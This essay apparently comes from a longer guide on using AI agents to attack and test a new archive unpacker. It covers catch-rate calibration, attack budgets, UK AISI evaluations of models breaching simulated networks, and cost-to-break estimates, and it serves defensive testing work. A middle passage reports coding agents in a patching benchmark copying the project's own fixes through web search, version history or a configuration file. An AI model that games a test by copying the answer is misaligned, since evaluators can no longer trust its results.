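If a pointed question helps, naming a good testing method might too. In September 2026, a software engineer published an experiment in which agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to implement Zstd, a compression format, in Rust. The experiment had 26 prompt conditions. One gave no instruction about testing, and most of the others named a technique or tool, such as fuzzing, property-based testing, writing the tests first, or one of several formal verification systems. Four more conditions supplied a *skill*, a file of instructions that an agent can open while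 it works. Each condition ran 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at very high effort, and the score was the share of runs whose program passed every hidden test.

Prompts that named a technique rarely scored higher than no instruction, which itself scored well above average. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher than no instruction, but the agents behaved no differently, so the difference was probably luck. Telling agents to write the tests first scored poorly. The highest score went to a short skill that the experimenter wrote in a couple of minutes. It told agents to name likely mistakes in advance and choose inputs that would expose them, though the agents ignored part of it.

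The ranking deserves little weight. With 80 runs per condition, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points, so two conditions would have to differ by about 15 points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. With 30 conditions, some will rank high by luck. The experimenter also cautioned against reading much into the order and spent most of the write-up on what the agents had done, which is more informative.

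The agents mostly had not used the techniques. They wrote the tests they would have written anyway, sometimes in the framework the prompt named. When they did use a formal tool, they tended to prove facts unrelated to the likely bugs. Agents told to fuzz mostly fed the program random bytes, which it rejected at the first check. They used structured random inputs, which follow the format closely enough to get past that check, in only 10 of 160 runs, and found real bugs with them in five of those 10.

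One agent correctly identified bit order as a risk, since Zstd writes one of its streams in one order and reads it in reverse. The agent derived the right behaviour separately, audited its code and wrote a test. But the test input was a palindrome, the same in both directions, so the test passed even though the program was wrong.

Differential testing, or comparing the results of two implementations on the same input, came third from last. No agent wrote two full implementations. In 135 of 160 runs, agents did something similar on a smaller scale, but where it might have caught a bug, they generally wrote the same thing twice, including the bug. This is a purer case of the shared failures Knight and Leveson found, since a single agent wrote both versions.

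The experiment also offers some evidence on whether the attacker should start with a fresh context. In one condition, agents had to audit their code after writing it. Almost all did, but they often repeated the code's mistake in the audit. The 42 runs in which the agent handed the audit to a separate agent scored worse than the rest, perhaps only because agents seek help when the work is going badly. Vagabond Research also rejects shared context as the explanation for its low review scores. There is therefore little direct evidence that a fresh context raises the catch rate. But it requires almost nothing extra, and it keeps the attacker from seeing the generator's arguments for the code. For the unpacker, the attacker should get the specification and the break definition, but not the conversation in which the generator concluded that the two sizes always agree.

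These agents were testing their own programs in a single uninterrupted run, so a dedicated attacker could do better. Maaz and colleagues' agent, which followed a set procedure, did find real bugs with property-based testing. An operator can also supply a script that builds valid archives and then alters one field at a time. The logs should record what share of the archives got past the unpacker's header check. If only 1% did, the other 99% tested nothing beyond that check, which is a small piece of the code.

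Similar inputs waste effort even when they are valid. Ma and colleagues model this with an effective number of tests,

n_eff ≈ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of tests and ρ is the average correlation between one test's exposing an error and another's doing so. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 an unlimited number of tests is worth only ten independent ones. If a single test exposes an error with probability 0.2, the ten expose it with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The ceiling is an approximation. For one particular program, truly random inputs will eventually hit any fault that they have some chance of hitting. But the formula is a fair description of an attacker that keeps producing variations on the same archive.

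### Reading the code or generating inputs

Fuzzers use crashes to detect bugs and newly reached code to measure progress. A *logic bug*, in which a program breaks a rule for how it should behave without necessarily crashing, often provides no such signal. In *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs and concluded that the simplest worked best.

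Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes a benchmark of 21 bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, three in zstd and one in the compression library Brotli. The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the source code as it was before each fix. It had three runs for each combination of method and bug, could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and learned the score only after the run ended. A bug counted as found if any submitted input made the fixed and unfixed versions behave differently. In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the code violated.

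| Method | Found without the rule | Found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 by reading the code; the engine confirmed 2 |

In agentic code review, the model looks for possible flaws in the code and tests whether they are real. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to prove the program correct, and each point where the proof fails suggests a bug (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*). Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete values, then uses a solver to find which inputs lead down a given path.

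The gap between reading and the other methods is large, but with only 21 bugs, the difference between code review and informal proofs (11 against 8) could easily be chance. Supplying the rule had the biggest effect, which agrees with the self-review study's finding that current models can usually recognise a violation once they know what to look for. As in that study, though, the researchers supplied the one rule that the code broke. An operator with 30 written rules does not know which of them the unpacker breaks, if any, and the attacker must divide its budget among them, so the result of 20 out of 21 is best read as an upper limit.

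The unpacker's attacker has an easier job than Mythos 5 had in one respect, because it can run the old C program during the attack and see at once whether an archive makes the outputs differ.

A much larger search had a similar result. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had a system called NOVA read the source code of 3,915 open-source projects. It reported 14,090 vulnerabilities that its own validation had confirmed. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026), only 1,121 of them, or 8%, were of kinds that fuzzers usually catch. Unit 42 has not named the affected projects, so outsiders cannot check the count. The 8% also exaggerates the weakness of fuzzing, because developers have been using fuzzers to find and fix bugs in popular open-source projects for years. A newly written unpacker has not been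 through this process and may still contain many faults that a fuzzer would find in an hour.

So the operator should use both, and let the reading direct the inputs. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, built an attacker that studies a competitor's solution to a programming problem, runs small probes to test its suspicions and then writes code that generates the breaking input. A break counted only if the input was valid, the standard solution handled it correctly and the target failed. All of the targets were wrong solutions that had already passed a weaker set of tests, much like a faulty unpacker late in the loop. The success rate depended heavily on the model:

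| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65% | 24% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51% | not given |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 36% | not given |
| Qwen3-32B | 24% | 10% |

None of these is a leading model now, but the comparison between DeepSeek V3.2 with and without reasoning is still useful. Reasoning before answering nearly tripled its success, so an operator who switches reasoning off to save money gets a much weaker attacker. Letting the attacker revise failed inputs mattered less. Without that step, GPT-5-Mini's success rate fell from 51% to 47%.

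A reader can also give a fuzzer a target to work toward. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes this approach in Code-Augur, which writes its assumptions into the program as assertions. The fuzzer is rewarded for inputs that come closer to violating an assertion, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Past bugs can also guide an attacker. Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, gave agents historical bugs and had them reason about where similar ones might remain. In about a month the agents found 37 distinct bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Starting from the same V8 bugs, they found 18 more in two other engines whose code is quite different. The bug trackers of the old C unpacker and other archive programs would therefore be useful to an attacker of the Rust version.

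An attacker that can't see the source works from the specification, so it can't pick up a mistaken assumption from the code or its comments, such as a note that an earlier function has already cleaned the path. This makes its misses somewhat more independent. But it also loses the main advantage a model has over a fuzzer, which is reading the code, and it has almost no chance of reaching a rare branch. It makes more sense as a second attacker than as the only one.

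The attacker should demonstrate a fault through the program's normal input, which for the unpacker is an archive, whatever else the attacker reads. A failure is a false alarm if it appears only when an internal function is called with arguments the program could never pass to it. *FM-Agent (2026)* describes a system that reasons about individual functions and then confirms suspected bugs with inputs to the whole program. The system found 522 new bugs in programs of 11,000 to 143,000 lines that coding agents had written. The developers had already used unit tests, integration tests, differential checks and code review by several agents, so these programs still contained many bugs after a varied set of checks.

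### What the catch rate measures

The catch rate, the share of faulty programs that the attacker exposes, depends on the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, its prompt, the budget and the oracle. Anthropic's 11 of 21, for example, is the rate over three runs combined. The rate for a single run could be from 17% to 52%, depending on how many of the three runs found each bug, and an operator who attacks once should use the single-run figure.

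An attacker's miss rate depends on whether you count faults or programs. If an unpacker has five faults, an attacker that finds one of them has shown that the program is faulty but missed 80% of the faults. Few faults are left at the end of the loop, so calibration works best on programs with one fault each, where the two rates are the same.

The miss rate, the share of faulty programs that pass the tests, also differs from the share of accepted programs that are faulty. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and submitted them to the stricter judge of the website LeetCode. LeetCode rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. These figures are shares of accepted programs, not miss rates. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions, the tests correctly reject 50, and the stricter judge rejects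 20 of the 50 that passed. Then 40% of the accepted solutions are faulty, but the tests missed 20 of the 70 faulty solutions, a miss rate of 29%. If the model wrote better code, a smaller share of the accepted programs would be faulty even with the same tests.

Test suites can catch most wrong programs on average and still miss every program of one kind. Ma and colleagues collected 1,840 problems, with about 37 wrong human submissions for each, and scored test suites in two ways. The *detection rate* is the chance that a suite exposes a given wrong submission. The *verifier accuracy* is the share of problems for which the suite exposes every known wrong submission. Their best method, which shows a model both correct and incorrect human solutions, reached a detection rate of 90.6% but a verifier accuracy of only 32.6%, meaning that at least one wrong submission passed the tests on about two-thirds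 of the problems.

If each wrong submission had the same independent chance of being missed, a suite would catch all 37 only about 3% of the time, but the real figure is ten times that. Some problems have fewer wrong submissions, which explains part of the difference, but the misses probably also cluster on particular problems. An attacker that catches 90% of bugs across many programs might therefore do far worse on a program whose difficult part it doesn't understand. It is better to measure the catch rate on the unpacker, or at least on other programs that read archives, than to borrow one from a public benchmark.

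### Planted faults, historical faults and mutated code

To measure a catch rate, the operator needs programs that are known to be faulty. There are three practical ways to get them.

To create *planted faults*, a person or a model deliberately breaks a version of the unpacker that seems sound, for example by removing the check on symbolic links or making a counter too small for archives above four gigabytes. The operator knows exactly what is wrong and can choose faults that matter. But planting them takes time, and the result depends on the imagination of whoever does it.

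*Mutated code* comes from a tool that makes small mechanical changes, such as turning `<` into `<=` or deleting a line. It can produce thousands of variants with very little effort. Some behave exactly like the original. No attacker can break those, so they make the catch rate look too low unless the operator removes them. Many of the others fail on the first ordinary archive, which makes the rate look too high. The operator should keep only the mutants that pass the existing tests, because an attacker adds nothing by finding bugs the tests already catch. Even then, a one-character change does not closely resemble the kind of bug that comes from misunderstanding a specification.

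*Historical faults* are bugs in real programs that were later fixed. They are the most realistic kind, and the fix supplies an oracle, as in Anthropic's study, because an input exposes the fault if the versions before and after the fix handle it differently. Their weakness is that the answer is often available somewhere.

Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes how easily coding agents found existing fixes when researchers at Northwestern University asked them to repair 112 real security bugs. With web search on, one agent fetched the project's own fix within its first four tool calls. Another searched the project's version history, found an earlier related fix and copied it almost line for line. In an early version of the setup, an agent read a configuration file that pointed to the correct patch. An attacker could find a fault in the same ways,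 so calibrating on historical faults requires a machine with no internet access, no version history and no files that reveal the answer.

The setup can also make an agent look worse than it is. Telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points, and a hidden background check made some commands stall. A low catch rate is therefore a reason to check the logs for setup problems before attributing the result to the model.

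Isolation does not help if the model memorized the bug in training. Anthropic tested for this by prompting nine models about the 21 bugs without showing them any code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 appeared to recall three, but it appeared to recall invented bugs about as often. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs made public through 2024, but at most one of the eleven made public after that.

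The researchers also had all nine models review code without the rule, and Help Net Security reports results for three. The last column covers only the nine bugs that no model recalled.

| Model | All 21 bugs | The 9 bugs no model recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 5 |

Newer models are clearly better attackers, and memory cannot be the whole explanation, because they also did better on the 9 bugs that no model recalled. Mythos 5.2 found 5 of those 9 bugs (56%) and 10 of the other 12 (83%), but these samples are too small to show whether memory helped. For a new program, which no model can have seen in training, 56% is the safer figure, with a 95% interval of about 27% to 81%. Even the bugs that no model recalled when asked may have been in the training data.

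The same runs turned up 316 distinct bugs outside the benchmark, by a model judge's count. Of these, 189 were already fixed or known to the maintainers. An operator who counts only the labelled faults should therefore not treat every other report as a false alarm.

A model's catch rate for one kind of fault is a poor predictor of its catch rate for another. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) covers a single kind of access-control flaw, in which a program checks who a user is but not whether that user may see the record they asked for. Semgrep, a security company, started from 275 human-reviewed labels in four codebases, 144 of which were real flaws. Models given only a standard prompt found between 6.7% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) and 38.2% (Claude Opus 5) of the real flaws. Claude Mythos, available only inside Anthropic's own security product, found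 20 of the 144, or 13.9%. A model that is good at finding logic bugs in SQLite can evidently miss most access-control flaws in a web application, though Semgrep notes that Anthropic's product searches for many kinds of flaw at once.

The tools around the model mattered more than the model. The share of flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied 6.5-fold across three sets of tools, and the best overall result, 72.2%, came with tools that Semgrep sells. A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how many flaws it found. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the most accurate reports, with 88.9% correct, but found the fewest flaws.

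The ranking is less reliable than the headline suggests. Semgrep used a model to match Mythos's reports to the labels and a fixed rule for the others, and says this choice affected the results enough to justify running them again. The percentages also seem to be calculated from different totals. Semgrep says the open-weight model GLM 5.2 cost $4.29 a run and $0.23 per real flaw, which implies about 19 flaws. That would be 13% of 144, not the 16.0% in the table. It would also be one fewer than Mythos found, although the post ranks GLM 5.2 ahead. An operator comparing two attackers should run both on the same faults and use the same oracle to count the results.

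### A worked calibration

Suppose the company prepares 40 copies of the unpacker, each with one planted fault that the existing tests don't catch. The attacker gets each copy in a fresh context with its full budget, and the oracle confirms each break. The attacker exposes the fault in 36 copies, so its estimated catch rate is 90% and its estimated miss rate is 10%.

Forty is a small sample. A standard way to put a range on such a proportion is the Wilson interval. With p = 0.9, n = 40 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

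(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The centre is 0.865 and the half-width is 0.095, so the interval runs from about 77% to 96%. The miss rate, which is what matters when the attacker finds nothing, could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 23%, nearly a sixfold range. A result of 360 out of 400 would narrow the interval to between 87% and 93%. Even a perfect score of 40 out of 40 would leave a lower limit of 91%.

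The calculation assumes that the 40 faults are independent. If ten of them are variations on `../`, the attacker will probably catch all ten or miss all ten, and the real uncertainty is larger. Attacking each copy five times shows how much the result varies between runs, but it doesn't add any new faults to the sample. Cost also limits the sample size. At $45 an attack, the average that Luo and colleagues reported for a Code-Augur audit, attacking 40 copies once each costs $1,800, and attacking 400 costs $18,000.

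The interval also accounts only for sampling error. It doesn't account for the possibility that planted faults are easier to find than real ones, which is likely for several reasons. Whoever plants a fault has to think of it first, and if one model thinks to plant it, another will think to look for it. A planted fault also tends to be inconsistent with the code around it. If someone deletes the check on symbolic links, the comment above it and its error message may remain, whereas a generator that misunderstood symbolic links would have written the comment, code and tests to match its misunderstanding. Finally, the real faults in a program near the end of the loop have already survived the generator's own checks and several rounds of attack, which the planted ones have not.

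A calibration that plants only slips could greatly overstate the attacker's catch rate. Suppose half of the generator's remaining faults are slips, of which the attacker catches 95%, and half are misunderstandings that the attacker shares, of which it catches 20%. The calibration would give a catch rate of 95%, but the true rate would be 57.5%, well outside any interval the operator is likely to have calculated.

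The operator can narrow the gap by having the faults planted by a different model or by a person who knows archive formats. It also helps to ask for misreadings of the specification as well as slips in the code, and to rewrite the surrounding comments and tests to match each fault. The most realistic faults come from the generator's own discarded drafts. A draft belongs in the set if a later attack broke it and the attacker under test has never seen it. These drafts are still biased toward faults that some attacker was able to find.

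Some of the copies should have no planted fault. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cites independent researchers who found that AI that detects nearly every real bug also reports plausible vulnerabilities in already patched, correct code. An attacker that reported every copy as broken would score 40 out of 40 if nobody checked its reports. A strict oracle rejects most such reports immediately, but when a model is the judge, the copies without planted faults show how many false alarms it accepts. The attacker may also find a real fault in these copies that nobody planted. Every copy will then have that fault, so the operator has to repair the base version and restart the calibration.

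The attacker should be measured again after any change, including a switch to a newer model. Semgrep found that GLM 5.3 did worse than GLM 5.2 on both accuracy and coverage. Faults that users or later attackers find in an accepted unpacker should go into the next set, since the attacker is known to have missed them.

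## Setting the attack budget

A catch rate applies only to the budget at which it was measured. The attacker that exposed 36 of 40 planted faults could spend $45 on each copy of the unpacker, and with $5 it would probably have exposed fewer. To choose a budget, the operator needs to know how many more faults the attacker would find with a larger one, and how the company's spending compares with what strangers might later spend attacking the same program. In April 2026, two programmers publicly disagreed about what such spending buys.

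### More tokens or a better model

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, by Drew Breunig, argues that a system's owner has to use more tokens finding exploits than attackers will. The title refers to the method Bitcoin uses to decide who adds the next block of transactions. Computers race to guess a number that meets a condition, so whoever does the most computing tends to win, and cleverness doesn't help. Breunig wrote this after reading about tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got further into a simulated company network the more tokens it used, with no sign of levelling off.

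Breunig concluded that popular open-source components remain valuable even when a model could rewrite them, because their many users can share the cost of searching them for exploitable flaws, although such a flaw is also worth more to criminals. Breunig also concluded that developers will probably add a hardening phase after development and review, in which a model looks for exploits "until the budget runs out". Breunig acknowledged that the rule would fail if models reached a point where they found little more by using more tokens.

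Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and writes as antirez, replied that they do reach such a point. In proof of work, enough guesses are guaranteed to produce a winning number, but repeated searches of one program by one model are not guaranteed to succeed. Each run may follow a different line of thought, but the code and the model allow only so many useful ones, and eventually the runs repeat each other. After that, the model's intelligence limits what more runs can find.

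Sanfilippo's example is a bug in how the operating system OpenBSD handles SACK, a feature of internet connections that lets a receiver report which pieces of data have arrived. The bug needs three conditions at once: the code doesn't check where a reported range starts, a number overflows, and the program then enters a branch that should never be reached with an empty pointer. When Sanfilippo tried weak models, they sometimes flagged the missing check or the overflow but didn't identify how the two combined. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report anything, because they invented fewer problems and still couldn't find the real one. This is an informal test on a single bug, but it shows why a weak attacker's complaint has little value when it is right only by luck.

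### What the AI Security Institute measured

The tests came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

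Later models did better within the same limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. By the summer, the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and succeeded once in ten attempts, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps. Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar results, since 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from 11% to 60%. But the gap between 11 and 28.5 steps on the same number of tokens is large, which supports Sanfilippo's view.

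The effect of the budget partly supports Breunig. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* finds that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate on shorter tasks. Equal gains therefore require ever larger increases in tokens. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is 4.6 doublings at about 5.4 points each. At the same pace, the model would need about 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60%.

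The pace probably would not hold that far. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off past some number of tokens in every period of model releases it examines. It also estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much compute when the model is used. More tokens can therefore substitute for some of a model's ability, but inefficiently and only until performance levels off.

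All of these tests used targets with a known way in. The Last Ones was built with a path to the end and has no defenders who might notice the intruder. A new unpacker may contain no fault, and finding a fault is a different job from moving through a network. The tests show that an attacker with a small budget can look much weaker than it is, but they don't show how many tokens to spend attacking an unpacker.

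Token counts are also a poor guide to the bill. Breunig put the cost of one Mythos attempt at $12,500, or $125 per million tokens. In AISI's tests of earlier models with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Those models were cheaper, and many runs ended early. Agents also use most of their tokens to reread text, and providers usually charge much less for that than for new output. An operator should record both the tokens and the bill.

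### When repeated runs stop helping

Breunig and Sanfilippo can both be right, about different faults. Suppose an attacker exposes 30% of the faults in a calibration set in a single run. Perhaps every fault has a probability of 0.3 of being exposed in each run. Or perhaps half of the faults have a probability of 0.6 and the other half have none, because the attacker doesn't understand them. The first run looks the same either way. If the runs are independent, the share of faults still unexposed develops like this:

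| Runs | Every fault at 0.3 | Half at 0.6, half at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 58% |
| 3 | 34% | 53% |
| 5 | 17% | 51% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 50% |

In the middle column, the operator can reduce the miss rate to nearly any level by adding runs. In the right-hand column, the third run adds little and the tenth adds almost nothing.

If each run has probability p of finding a particular fault, that fault goes undetected through n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. The miss rate is the average of this over all faults. Because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p, its average is never below its value at the average p. An operator who measures a miss rate of 70% in one run and calculates 0.7^10 for ten runs therefore gets the lowest miss rate consistent with the measurement.

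Repeating the calibration shows which case is closer to the truth. With 40 planted faults and five runs on each, the operator should expect about 7 faults to survive every run in the first case and about 20 in the second. At $45 a run, this costs $9,000, but the operator can save most of it by repeating only the attacks that failed. If the attacker that exposed 36 of the 40 faults misses the other four in four more runs on each, the operator would do better to spend the money for further runs on a different attacker.

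### More probes, and more false alarms

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, ran a test closer to the loop. GPT-5.4 wrote code for the 119 security-related tasks in the CWEval benchmark, and four models attacked it with *probes*, short scripts that run the code on hostile input. An automatic verifier judged the results. The table gives the share of tasks in which the verifier flagged at least one probe.

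| Attacker | 1 probe | 2–5 probes | 5–10 probes | 10–20 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 26.9% | 36.1% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 26.1% | 33.6% | 38.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.3% | 22.7% | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14.3% | 14.3% | 16.8% | 16.8% |

Le and colleagues conclude that weaker attackers level off earlier. The smallest model clearly did, but GPT-OSS-120B gained as much from the last increase in budget as GPT-5.4 did. The smallest model also wrote an average of only 4.5 probes when asked for 10 to 20, so it used only part of its budget. Even so, GPT-5.4 did much better with fewer probes, reaching 26.9% with an average of four.

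Some of the 119 programs had no vulnerability to find, so these percentages are not catch rates. Some of the increase may also be false alarms. In a separate test on inputs with known answers, the full verifier wrongly flagged 2.7% of the safe ones. If that rate applied independently to every probe, the chance of a false alarm on a secure program would rise from 2.7% with one probe to 33% with 14.7, the average number GPT-5.4 wrote at the largest budget. False alarms on the same program probably tend to occur together, which would lower the 33% figure, but the effect is too large to ignore.

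For the unpacker, the oracle can wrongly flag no more than about one attempt in 100,000 if the chance of a false alarm in a sound program is to stay below 1% over 1,000 independent attempts. A comparison with the old C program might achieve this if the operator has listed the harmless differences. A model's judgement almost certainly won't, so a large budget needs an oracle that raises fewer false alarms.

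In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-5.4 which category of weakness to look for and asked for two to five probes. A correct hint made almost no difference, but a wrong one reduced the share of flagged tasks from 26.9% to 16.8%. An operator who assigns each run one rule from the break definition, as the self-review results suggested, should therefore reserve part of the budget for runs without an assigned rule.

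### Why each further fault costs more

Fuzzing offers a longer record of what happens as budgets grow. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent running two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs. But finding more bugs in the same time requires exponentially more machines. If one doubling finds three new bugs, the next also finds about three, even though it adds twice as many machines.

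Böhme and Falk explain the pattern with a simple model. If a random input triggers a fault with probability p, n inputs trigger it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. That probability stays near zero until n approaches 1/p, then rises to nearly one. A fault triggered by one input in a thousand therefore takes about a thousand inputs to find, and a fault triggered by one in a billion takes about a billion. If the faults are spread evenly over these orders of magnitude, each doubling of n reveals the same number of new faults. In one simulation, Böhme and Falk spread 1,000 faults over 32 doublings, or about 31 per doubling.

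The result assumes that the fuzzer stays the same and chooses its inputs at random. It also assumes that the machines share their discoveries without overhead, which makes the estimate optimistic. Finally, the faults must range from very common to very rare, with many more rare ones. The exponential rule doesn't hold if only one fault remains or if all faults are equally hard to trigger. Böhme and Falk also estimated the results of most of the larger campaigns by dividing the times recorded on one machine by the hypothetical number of machines, rather than running those campaigns.

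An attacker that reads code does not pick archives at random, so the rule may not apply to it, but the similar pattern in AISI's tests makes the rule a reasonable first guess. Practitioners who responded to Böhme and Falk pointed out that a better fuzzer can cut the computing needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude, for example by generating inputs that follow the file format. They made essentially the same point as Sanfilippo, six years before he did and about a different tool.

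### Outspending a stranger

Suppose the company spends $10,000 attacking the unpacker and fixes every fault it finds, and then a stranger spends $1,000 with the same model and tools. If the runs are independent, the stranger's search is statistically a continuation of the company's, so on average it will find as many new faults as the company would have found with another $1,000. The company is protected only to the extent that this number is small, and spending ten times as much as the stranger does not guarantee that it is.

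Ross Anderson, a security researcher, gave an extreme example in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). A huge program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to appear on average. An attacker can test for 1,000 hours a year and a defender for 10 million. The expected number of bugs that t hours of testing find is

1,000,000 × (1 − e^(−t / 1,000,000,000)).

The attacker can therefore expect to find one bug, and the defender 9,950. But those 9,950 are just under 1% of all the bugs, so the chance that they include the attacker's bug is also just under 1%. Even if the defender fixes all of them before the attacker starts, the number of bugs the attacker can expect to find falls only from 1 to 0.99, although the defender has put in 10,000 times as much effort. After ten years at this pace, the attacker would have found about ten bugs, and the defender would know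 of about one of them.

The argument depends on the number of bugs. If the program had ten such bugs instead of a million, the attacker would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding any of them in a year, whatever the defender did. Anderson's example fits an operating system full of rare faults better than a small unpacker after several rounds of repair. It also assumes that both sides test in the same way, but the defender could use a better method or remove a whole class of bugs at once, as the company does by moving from C to Rust.

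When faults follow Böhme and Falk's pattern, outspending the stranger does help. If each doubling of the budget exposes k new faults, the company spends N and the stranger then spends M, the stranger should find about

k × log₂(1 + M/N)

faults that the company missed. With k = 2, a stranger who spends as much as the company finds two, one who spends a tenth as much finds 0.27, and one who spends a hundredth finds 0.03. For Breunig's rule to give much protection, the company has to spend far more than the stranger, and M has to include every stranger who might attack.

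One figure in Böhme and Falk's illustration also seems inconsistent with the formula. They imagine that Google fuzzes its software on 2.5 million machines, a hundred times its usual number, and finds and fixes five more critical bugs. They put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines finds another at about 15% or less. But five bugs over a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings, is 0.75 per doubling. At that rate, the formula gives the attacker 1.2 new bugs on average and roughly a 70% chance of finding at least one. Dividing one bug, instead of five, by the 6.6 doublings gives 15%.

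The operator can tell which of these patterns applies from when the breaks occurred. In Anderson's example, the attacker finds almost as many bugs in the second half of the budget as in the first. In Böhme and Falk's, the attacker finds as many in the second half as in each earlier doubling of the budget. An attacker that has run out of ideas finds none in the second half. Giving the same attacker much more money makes sense only if breaks are still arriving.

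### Cost-to-break

In 2002, the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring security in money. A system's *cost-to-break* is the lowest expected cost, to anyone, of finding and exploiting a vulnerability in it. The company can compare this with what a break would be worth to a criminal. If breaking the unpacker costs $50,000 and brings in $5,000, a criminal who wants a profit won't attack it.

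An attack budget measures the cost of finding a break for one particular attacker. Suppose the attacker finds breaks at random, at a constant rate per dollar, and spends C on average before finding one. The chance that it finds nothing after spending B is e^(−B/C), which falls to 5% when B is about three times C. So if twenty runs at $45 each, or $900 in total, leave the unpacker unbroken, the operator can be 95% confident that C is at least $300 for this attacker, and reporting a cost-to-break of $900 would overstate the evidence threefold.

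The figure doesn't establish what an attack would cost anyone else. A stranger may have a better model or know a trick that works on other archive programs, and Schechter's definition uses the lowest cost to any attacker. But if the attacker breaks the unpacker after spending $40, anyone with the same model and tools could have done the same for roughly that price. The attack measures only the cost of finding a fault, unless the operator requires a working exploit.

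For some widely used products, the market price of exploits provides an estimate. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, by the security company AISLE, mentions a price of $9 million for a chain of exploits that takes over an iPhone. AISLE argues that prices keep rising despite better tools because each stronger model brings a new set of difficult flaws within reach, though the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. No such market exists for a newly written unpacker.

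### Why the figure expires

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, before anyone had deployed it.

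The cost of finding the weakness changed during those two years because the best available attacker changed, while HAWK stayed the same. The $100,000 covers only a successful attack and leaves out whatever anyone spent on designs that were not broken, so it does not mean that $100,000 will break a typical candidate. HAWK is also a mathematical design, so one flaw affects every program that implements it, while most faults in an unpacker are local mistakes.

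An operator should record the date and the exact model version with any cost-to-break figure. Two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, but the newer one solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the older one in 3. Falling prices can also lower the cost to break a program, even when models stay the same. If the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold in a year, a program that cost $3,000 to break will cost $300 a year later.

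The history of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, suggests the opposite. Its developers had already fixed hundreds of bugs with the help of earlier AI tools when Mythos analysed its source code. Mythos then found one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity, according to easytool-me's *Mythos Finds a curl Vulnerability* (2026), which summarises an announcement by curl's lead developer. Fixing the bugs found with weaker models had apparently removed most of what a stronger one could find.

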